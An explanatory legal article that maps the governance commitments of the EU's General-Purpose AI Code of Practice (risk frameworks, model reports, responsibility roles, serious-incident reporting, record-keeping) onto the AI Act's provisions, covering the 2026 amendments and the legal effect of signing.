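# The governance measures of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and their legal basis in the AI Act

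## What did Working Group 4 write, and which law does it serve?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use, but Chapter V concerns the models inside those products. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

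The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with Chapter V of the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, serve Article 53 of the Act, and the third, on safety and security, serves Article 55. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting in four working groups. Working Group 4 dealt with governance: who inside a company is responsible for the risks of its most advanced models, what the company reports to the regulator, and what it records and publishes. The regulator is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

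### What every provider must do

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, however modest the model. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, each provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
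- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

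Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary. A developer who publicly releases a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

These are mostly duties to document information and share it. The copyright policy is the only requirement in the article that concerns how a provider is run internally. A company could comply without having a risk officer or a safety policy, and without its board ever discussing the model.

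### What the Act adds for models with systemic risk

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the companies that build on it. A harm that an older, weaker model could cause just as well would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

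The Code makes this abstract definition more concrete. Its Safety and Security Chapter lists four risks that every signatory (a provider that has signed the Code or the Chapter) must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the Chapter in full.

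Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, on top of those in Article 53. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page carries their full wording. In summary, under Article 55(1) the provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses, and documenting those tests;
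- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- (c) keep track of, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

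Only point (c) describes something a company lawyer would immediately recognise as a governance procedure. Point (b) is by far the broadest of the four, and it leaves the means open, with no mention of a written risk policy, a responsible executive or a regular report to the regulator. Much of the argument over Working Group 4's text is about how much a duty to "assess and mitigate" requires.

### Which companies this reaches

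According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into the Act's systemic-risk category if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). This threshold is a proxy for being at the frontier, and it was reasonable when few companies could afford so much computation. In a question-and-answer document from early 2025, the European Commission put the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions and wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic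 risk.

The people who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter wrote in a statement published with the final text that they had assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They doubted that the threshold would keep the number so low, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. One provider can have many models, but hundreds are unlikely to come from only 5 to 15 providers for long. The drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, explore measures other than computation, and state publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

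The assumption matters especially for the governance rules. The Chapter includes a board risk committee and an internal audit function, which are normal to expect of a very large technology company but more demanding for a firm of forty people that has crossed a computing threshold. The Chapter also includes simplified versions for smaller companies.

### What Article 56 has codes cover

Articles 53 and 55 bind providers, while Article 56 is mainly an instruction to the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, about what a code of practice should contain. *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the article as enacted in 2024. The Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes "cover at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". Two of the four issues listed next concern Article 53, which are keeping documentation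 current and the level of detail in the training summary. Another is identifying the type and nature of systemic risks.

The remaining issue, in Article 56(2)(d), matters most for Working Group 4. Codes are to cover the measures, procedures and modalities for "the assessment and management of the systemic risks ...", and the related documentation. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, consider their severity and probability, and take into account the specific challenges of tackling them, given the ways they may emerge and materialise along the AI value chain.

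Point (d) is worded more broadly than Article 55. Providers must "assess and mitigate" risks, whereas codes are to cover their "assessment and management", along with procedures and documentation. In ordinary corporate usage, managing a risk includes deciding who is responsible for it and who checks their work, so point (d) comes closer to corporate governance than anything else in the three articles. It widens what the drafters of a code could write about, but it places no duty on any company. Whether it also widens what a provider must do is a separate question.

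Article 56(4) requires the Office and the Board to aim for codes that set clear objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, with performance indicators where appropriate. Article 56(5) requires the Office to aim to have participants report regularly on how they are carrying out their commitments, with allowance for differences in size and capacity.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, replaced Article 56(6), which governs how the authorities assess a code. It did not change Article 56(2)(d) or Articles 51 to 55.

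### How the Code came about

The drafters had little time, because Article 56 required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the European Commission could lay down common rules. Work began in autumn 2024 with an online plenary. The Commission reported afterwards that it had selected the chairs and vice-chairs, all independent experts, through an open call.

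The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, lists the topics assigned to each working group. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Group 2 the identification and assessment of systemic risk, Group 3 technical mitigation, and Group 4 "governance risk mitigation for systemic risk". Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired Group 4. Its vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

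By then the public consultation had received nearly 430 submissions, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society were taking part. The AI Office published the second draft on schedule, on 19 December 2024. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, with 2 commitments for all providers and 16 more for those whose models carry systemic risk. The final text came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. Its Safety and Security Chapter has ten commitments.

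In the first draft, the chairs said they had not yet included exhaustive references to the Act and expected to add them later. The final Chapter cites the Act in many places, including Article 56(2)(d) in its recital on proportionality (a recital is an introductory statement of reasons or principles). But none of its ten commitments cites the point of Article 55(1) that it serves, so readers have to work out the legal basis of each measure themselves.

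### Which commitments are the governance commitments

Authorship is also hard to trace, because the final Chapter credits Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 jointly and does not mark who wrote what. The first and third drafts listed the chairs by working group, and the first draft had a separate heading for governance.

The best guide is an entry in the Chapter's glossary. It divides the mitigation of systemic risk into safety mitigations (Commitment 5), security mitigations (Commitment 6) and "governance mitigations", which it locates in Commitment 1 and Commitments 7 to 10. In outline, signatories promise the following:

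- Commitment 1: to adopt, apply and update a Framework, the company's own document on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and to give the AI Office access to it.
- Commitment 7: to give the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards, in principle by the time the model goes on the market, and to keep it up to date.
- Commitment 8: to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, give those people adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.
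- Commitment 9: to track, document and report serious incidents.
- Commitment 10: to keep records of how the company carries out the Chapter, and to publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

The glossary and the drafts suggest that these five commitments represent Working Group 4's subject, but the glossary only defines a term and does not record authorship. The first draft's table of contents mostly supports this inference. The table below compares the relevant measures in that draft with the parts of the final Chapter that cover the same subject.

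| Measure in the first draft | Its heading there | Nearest match in the final Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Safety and Security Framework | None of the three groups' headings | Commitment 1 |
| 13. Safety and Security Reports | Technical risk mitigation | Commitment 7 |
| 15. Systemic risk ownership | Governance | Measure 8.1 |
| 16. Adherence and adequacy assessment | Governance | Measure 1.3 |
| 17. Independent expert assessments | Governance | Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5 |
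| 18. Serious incident reporting | Governance | Commitment 9 |
| 19. Whistleblowing protections | Governance | Measure 8.3 |
| 20. Notifications | Governance | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 |
| 21. Documentation | Governance | Measure 10.1 |
| 22. Public transparency | Governance | Measure 10.2 |

Commitments 8, 9 and 10 almost certainly come from the governance part of the first draft. The origin of the Framework and the Model Report is less certain. The first draft placed the Framework before all three groups' sections, as something common to them, and put the reports under technical mitigation, which was Group 3's field. Assessment by outside experts began under governance but ended up among the rules on evaluating models, outside the glossary's list. Working Group 4 may therefore not have written all five commitments, but may have written some of the rules on outside assessment. The glossary's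 grouping is still the better one to use for the legal question, because it is part of the text that companies have signed.

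## Which provision of the AI Act supports each governance commitment?

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers only in general terms to the legal basis of the five commitments. It cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 for the systemic-risk part as a whole, and Article 56(5) for regular reporting to the AI Office. The table below pairs each commitment with the binding provision closest to it.

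| Commitment | Closest binding provision | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Article 55(1)(b) | A written policy with deadlines, a yearly assessment, and access for the AI Office without a request |
| 7. Model Report | Articles 55(1)(a), 55(1)(b) and 53(1)(a), with Annex XI | A reasoned case that the risks are acceptable, due by market launch, with regular updates |
| 8. Responsibility | Article 55(1)(b), read with recital 114 | Defined roles at every level, resources, and a healthy risk culture |
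| 9. Serious incidents | Article 55(1)(c) | Deadlines in days, follow-up reports, and a category for cybersecurity breaches |
| 10. Records and publication | Article 53(1)(a), with Annex XI; Article 55(1)(b) for publication | Ten-year retention, records of key decisions, and published summaries where necessary |

The Code stays closest to the Act on incidents and technical records, and goes furthest from its wording on how a company organises itself.

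### Commitment 1: the Framework

Measure 1.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the Framework to describe the company's processes at a high level and explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The usual method is to define tiers of model capability and the safeguards the company would need at each. The company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

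Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention a policy document. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should do this continuously, for example by adopting risk-management policies, "such as accountability and governance processes". A Framework is clearly such a policy, but the recital mentions these policies only as an example, and recitals are not legally binding.

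Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Under the Code, the provider must then confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirming the Framework means obtaining whatever approvals the provider's own governance procedures require.

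A company that learns on 1 March that a training run will cross the computing threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that last day, it has until 12 April to confirm the Framework, or less time if it wants to launch before 26 April. Article 52(1) sets the starting point for this timetable but requires only the notification.

The provider must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming it. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a provider to hand over such a policy without being asked. Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, but only "as necessary" for the Commission to exercise its powers.

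Every 12 months after launch, the company must assess the Framework, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework or its adherence to it has been materially undermined. A near miss with a similar model from another company could be such a ground. The assessment has two parts:

- whether the Framework suits the company's models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months;
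- whether the company has followed the Framework, including any departures from it and the reasons for them.

If the company finds a risk of future departures, it must plan how to prevent them. The word "continuously" in recital 114 supports repeated assessment of the risks, but the Act sets no interval and does not mention a company reviewing its own policy.

### Commitment 7: the Model Report

Much of a Model Report's content overlaps with the technical documentation that Article 53(1)(a) requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page lists the minimum content of that documentation. For every model, the documentation must cover the architecture, training process and training data. For models with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail and, where applicable, its adversarial testing, adaptations such as fine-tuning, and the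 system architecture. Article 55(1)(a) separately requires providers to document adversarial testing.

The Code requires more detail on some of these subjects. For example, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed. This is the most important part of the report, but it has no counterpart in Annex XI. A company could complete every item in that annex without arguing that its model was safe enough to release. Measure 7.2 is therefore based on Article 55(1)(b), on the view that assessing a risk includes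 reaching a conclusion about it.

The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and report material changes in the wider risk landscape. Examples of such changes include a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, or a development that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to read. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development but does not mention forecasts or research findings.

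The Act and the Code also differ in timing. Under Article 53(1)(a), a provider keeps documentation ready and supplies it to the AI Office "upon request". Under the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require. The signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but must then provide without delay an interim report with the justification and the information on the risk landscape.

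After launch, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the update before the changed version goes on the market. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless:

- the model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies and the tools or access available to it have not changed since the last report;
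- the company will launch a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", which broadly means that it poses no materially greater risk than a reference model, usually one that has already been through a full assessment.

Smaller companies may give less detail where their size and capacity require it.

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 sets a six-month cycle. Article 56(5) comes closest by directing the AI Office to aim for regular reports from participants in a code. The third draft described the Model Report in similar terms, as a way for signatories to report on how they were implementing the Code. But Article 56(5) covers only participants, so it gives no basis for expecting the same reports from a provider that has not signed.

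### Commitment 8: who is responsible

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates, and assign parts of this to the managers below them.
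- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, including by conducting risk assessments. That person must not also run research, product development or any other core activity that may produce systemic risk.
- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit or someone similar gives the supervisory board assurance about whether the company's processes are adequate, with the support of an internal audit function or equivalent and outside auditors as appropriate.

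Banks and insurers divide responsibilities in much the same way, mainly so that the people who want to launch a product are not the only ones who judge its risks. A signatory may use a different arrangement, as long as it clearly allocates the four responsibilities in a way that suits its structure. If it does, Measure 8.1 includes internal and external auditors only "if available". Following the model arrangement does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with Article 55, because the presumption covers only Measure 8.1.

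The presumed arrangement is lighter for smaller companies. One board member can take the place of the committee, and the board can review the company's processes itself instead of relying on an audit function. One executive must still be in charge of support and monitoring, but the ban on that executive also running research does not appear to apply to smaller companies.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people with these responsibilities. These resources include staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team without enough computing power may be unable to run its evaluations.

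Measure 8.3 lists examples of a healthy risk culture, such as leaders explaining the Framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Non-retaliation was a separate commitment in the third draft, but it is one of seven examples in the final Chapter. Unlike the draft, the final wording also protects people who publish such information. Obligations under EU whistleblower law apply separately, and the Chapter does not change them.

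Commitment 8 has less textual support than the other four. The words "accountability and governance processes" in recital 114 describe it well, but they do not appear in any of Articles 51 to 56. The July 2026 amendments did not change this, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The new Article 60a requires "effective governance and accountability arrangements", but this requirement applies to member states' frameworks for testing certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, not to providers of general-purpose models.

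Commitment 8's link to a binding article depends on what "mitigate" means in Article 55(1)(b). The Chapter's glossary treats governance measures as a form of mitigation. If the Act uses "mitigate" in the same sense, assigning responsibility for a risk is part of mitigating it. If the word covers only measures that act on the model or its use, Commitment 8 has no counterpart in Article 55.

### Commitment 9: serious incidents

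Commitment 9 repeats most of Article 55(1)(c), including the words "without undue delay". Its measures specify what a company must report and when. The initial report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses, can follow. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

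On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c). According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields match the information required under Commitment 9. The Commission thus uses the Code's list for a duty that also binds companies that have not signed the Code. However, the template does not fully reflect the Code's sequence of reports, because it has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

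The deadlines resemble those for providers of high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out:

| Outcome | Code, Measure 9.3 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
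| Widespread infringement, broadly a breach of EU law harming people's collective interests in several member states | No separate category | 2 days |

The matching figures suggest that the drafters borrowed from Article 73, but the two sets of rules differ. Reports on high-risk systems generally go to national market surveillance authorities, whereas reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, as applicable, to national authorities. The Article 73 deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, while the Code's run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be considerably later. Article 73 also requires an immediate report once the provider has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, with the number of days as an outer limit. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, published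 in September 2025, does not cover Article 55(1)(c).

The five-day category fits the Act least well. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of a model's parameters is not one of these outcomes. It could lead to one, for example if the thieves used the model to disable a power grid, but the theft alone does not clearly qualify.

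The European Commission's *Recital 115* page supports the same reading, since it treats model theft, leaks and cyberattacks as matters of cybersecurity protection, which Article 55(1)(d) covers without imposing a duty to report. Under the Chapter's glossary, the Act's definition of a term prevails over any competing interpretation. On a strict reading, the five-day deadline would therefore apply only to breaches that also meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), although Measure 9.3 lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

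A hypothetical case shows the order of the reports. A water company uses an AI assistant that runs on a signatory's model. On 1 March 2027, the assistant issues a faulty command that destroys the pumps, causing a serious and irreversible disruption to the water supply. The signatory sees the news but has no reason to connect the disruption with its model until 8 March, when the software firm that built the assistant contacts it.

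- **10 March:** the initial report is due, two days after the signatory learned of its model's involvement. The signatory files it that day and notes what it does not yet know.
- **7 April and 5 May:** intermediate reports are due, because the signatory must provide an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved.
- **20 May:** the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm as far as possible and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Under the Code, the incident is now resolved.
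- **19 July:** the final report, including the root cause analysis, is due within 60 days.

If the assistant was a high-risk system and its provider heard about the incident on 1 March, Article 73 would require that provider to report by 3 March. Article 55(1)(c) requires the signatory to report "without undue delay" but does not set any of the dates above.

### Commitment 10: records and publication

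The first part of Measure 10.1 closely follows the Act. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, their evaluations and their safety mitigations, and provide these to the AI Office on request. The first three items correspond to Annex XI, in places almost word for word. The safety mitigations correspond only in part, because the annex covers changes to the model such as fine-tuning but does not mention external safeguards such as output filters.

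Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. Article 53 sets no retention period. However, a provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and Article 54(3) requires that representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation available for ten years. The Code applies the same period directly to every signatory, including companies based in the EU, which have no such representative.

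Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management. If they rely on a particular best practice or a newer method to comply with the Chapter, they must be able to justify that choice. They need not keep these records in one place and can compile them when the AI Office asks. Annex XI does not require a record of management decisions, but Article 54(3) requires a foreign provider's representative to supply, on a reasoned request, whatever is necessary to demonstrate compliance. For some companies, that could include similar material.

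Measure 10.2 requires Signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, or a Framework summary if all their models do.

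The only thing Articles 53 and 55 require providers to publish is a summary of training content, so Measure 10.2 has to rely on Article 55(1)(b). The measure stays close to that provision by requiring a company to publish only where publication itself helps to assess or mitigate a risk. For instance, outside researchers might need to know which safeguards a company uses in order to test them. The final measure omits the third draft's additional reference to "the public understanding of systemic risks". It also does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory decides first.

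## What does a company gain in law by following the Code?

Following the Code helps a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, but the company can also show this in other ways. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(2) sets out three routes, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in the version that applies since the July 2026 amendments:

- The provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard comes out.
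- The provider may follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body develops at the Commission's request. This gives the provider a "presumption of conformity" for the duties that the standard covers.
- A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Article 53(4) offers the same routes for the duties of all providers.

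This mixture of free choice and pressure comes from the political negotiations over the Act. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for the largest models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The final Act does not require companies to sign a code, but a company that doesn't sign has to explain what it does instead.

### Why a code proves less than a standard

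Following a harmonised standard on managing systemic risk would give a company a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the Commission. The Commission would have to assume that the company complied with the duties the standard covered, unless it could show that the company did not. Following a code is only evidence of compliance, which the Commission can weigh against other evidence in each case.

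Suppose a signatory has a Framework and a board risk committee, and delivers its Model Reports on time. It then releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks, a risk its own tests had suggested. Its records would show that it had assessed the risk and made someone responsible for it, but the Commission could still find that it had not mitigated the risk as Article 55(1)(b) requires.

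The EU legislature describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (recital 41 of the 2026 amending law, EUR-Lex). The position that Euronews (2025) attributed to the Commission, that signatories "are deemed compliant" with the Act, is therefore too strong.

Companies should also be cautious because a code can require less than the Act does. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep information about energy consumption up to date, including for a model's development, while the Code appears to contain an exemption. The European Ombudswoman has asked the Commission to clarify the matter, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The dispute concerns technical documentation, not the governance commitments, but if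 the complaint is right, a company could follow the Code and still fall short of Article 53.

Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because the binding duties are in Articles 53 and 55. A signatory that delivers a Model Report three weeks late, for example, has departed from the Code but has not necessarily infringed the law. However, it can no longer simply point to the Code as evidence of compliance on that point, and would have to show by other means that it assessed and mitigated the risks in time.

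Companies cannot yet use the stronger route, because no harmonised standard covers Article 55. There is no public sign that the Commission has requested one. The 2026 amending law added a duty for the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but that duty concerns high-risk AI systems and related product legislation, not general-purpose models.

The words "until a harmonised standard is published" suggest that companies could no longer rely on the Code once a standard comes out, at least for the duties that the standard covers. The Act does not explain how the change would work. Article 56(8) directs the AI Office to encourage efforts to adapt codes in light of emerging standards, so a revised Code might continue alongside a standard that covers only some of the duties.

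### What makes a code "approved"?

Under the last sentence of Article 55(2), a provider needs alternative means if it does not adhere to an "approved" code. The Act does not define the word, and as enacted in 2024, Article 56(6) contained two procedures that might have counted as approval:

| | Adequacy assessment | General validity |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission |
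| Form | A published assessment | An implementing act, a formal legal measure that member states' representatives examine first |
| Question or effect | Whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Approval of the code, with "general validity within the Union" |
| Used for the Code? | Yes, on 1 August 2025 | No |

If approving a code required an implementing act, the signatories had all signed an unapproved text, and each still had to demonstrate alternative means of compliance.

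The wording of Article 56(6) favoured this stricter reading, because the verb "approve" appeared only in the paragraph on implementing acts. The Commission's question-and-answer document on the Code also supported this reading. In it, the Commission linked approval by implementing act to general validity, and explained that this means adherence "becomes a means to demonstrate compliance".

The better argument is that an adequacy assessment was enough. Article 56 seems to borrow from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, under which a supervisory authority first approves a code of conduct and the Commission can then give it general validity. If the AI Act works the same way, a code is approved before the question of general validity arises.

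Under this reading, each procedure also suits its consequences. Letting companies use a code as evidence is a modest effect, so a published assessment seems sufficient. General validity would presumably have done more, since otherwise a separate procedure would have had little point. Plausibly, it would have made the code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed it, and it makes sense to require a formal act for that.

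The European Commission adopted the more lenient reading in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, eight days after the Code. Under the guidelines, providers can demonstrate compliance through a code that the AI Office and the Board have assessed as adequate. The two bodies published positive assessments on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply.

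### How the 2026 amendment changed the rules

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since removed most of the uncertainty. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes the result. The regulation also deleted the paragraph on implementing acts and general validity.

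The legislature reasoned in recital 41 that codes have too little legal effect to need a formal act of approval, and that providers should be able to rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites "Article 54(2)" as one basis for this reliance, but that paragraph concerns the authorised representatives of foreign companies, so the legislature almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

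The amendment has three further consequences:

- The word "approved" is still in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), although no procedure for general-purpose model codes now has that name. A very literal reader could argue that no such code can ever be approved, but this would make the word pointless and contradict recital 41.
- The Board used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office. It now gives an opinion, and the Commission decides.
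- The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity. If that status would have ruled out alternative means, companies that have not signed are now safer in choosing their own.

Under Article 56(9), the Commission may still impose detailed rules on all providers by adopting common rules for Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission now makes that assessment, but the legislature did not update the paragraph's reference to the AI Office. The power has no obvious use while the positive assessment of the Code stands. But that assessment could change, because the Commission must keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives.

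In July 2026, the Commission also assessed the adequacy of a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*.

### What the Commission offers signatories

Because the Act gives codes so little formal effect, most of the benefit of signing comes from how the Commission intends to treat signatories. According to the guidelines:

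- the Commission will generally place more trust in signatories and will focus its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments;
- it may treat commitments that a company has carried out under a code as a mitigating factor when setting a fine;
- companies that have not signed are expected to report their alternative measures to the AI Office, and may receive more requests for information;
- a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits for the duties which that chapter covers.

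The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means. They describe how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it, so they do not give signatories immunity. The Commission also promises only that it "may" take commitments into account when setting fines, and the guidelines do not specify the size of any reduction.

The first of these benefits probably matters most for the governance commitments. A company can work out roughly what Article 55(1)(c) requires when a serious incident happens, but it is much harder to know how much internal governance is enough to "assess and mitigate" a risk under Article 55(1)(b). The Code sets a standard that the Commission has accepted in advance, so a signatory can expect questions about whether it actually has, for example, an independent risk officer, while a company that has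 not signed may first have to argue about whether it needs one.

Signatories also have some influence over how the Code works in practice. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The European Commission expects signing to reduce companies' administrative burden and give them more legal certainty than other methods of showing compliance would.

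### Who has signed, and what partial signature means

At the start of August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Commission warned that new signatories might not appear on the list immediately.

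Several of the signatories on this list are small firms that may have no model with systemic risk, so its length is a poor guide to how many companies carry out the governance commitments. Shortly before enforcement began, Tech Policy Press noted that Meta, which had criticised the Code in 2025 as a threat to innovation, had not signed.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. The Act does not clearly provide for signing that chapter alone. Article 56(7) lets providers without systemic-risk models limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, which in practice means signing only the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Commission accepted xAI's signature but stated that the company must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means".

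xAI is therefore in the same position as a full signatory on governance. It can rely on its Framework, its Model Reports and its allocation of responsibility as evidence under Article 55. But it has to show the Commission that its copyright policy complies with the Act without relying on the Code.

Some of the records that xAI keeps under Commitments 7 and 10 also belong in its technical documentation under Article 53(1)(a), and xAI can use them for both purposes. But the Safety and Security Chapter covers only Article 55, so under Article 53 those records would count as part of xAI's alternative means of compliance and would not bring the benefits of signing the Transparency Chapter.

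A court is unlikely to rule on whether a company can validly sign only part of the Code. Companies benefit from being able to choose which parts to sign, and as long as the Commission accepts their choices, neither side has much reason to bring a case.

### What has happened since enforcement began

The Commission could not enforce the duties in Articles 53 and 55 until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Providers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

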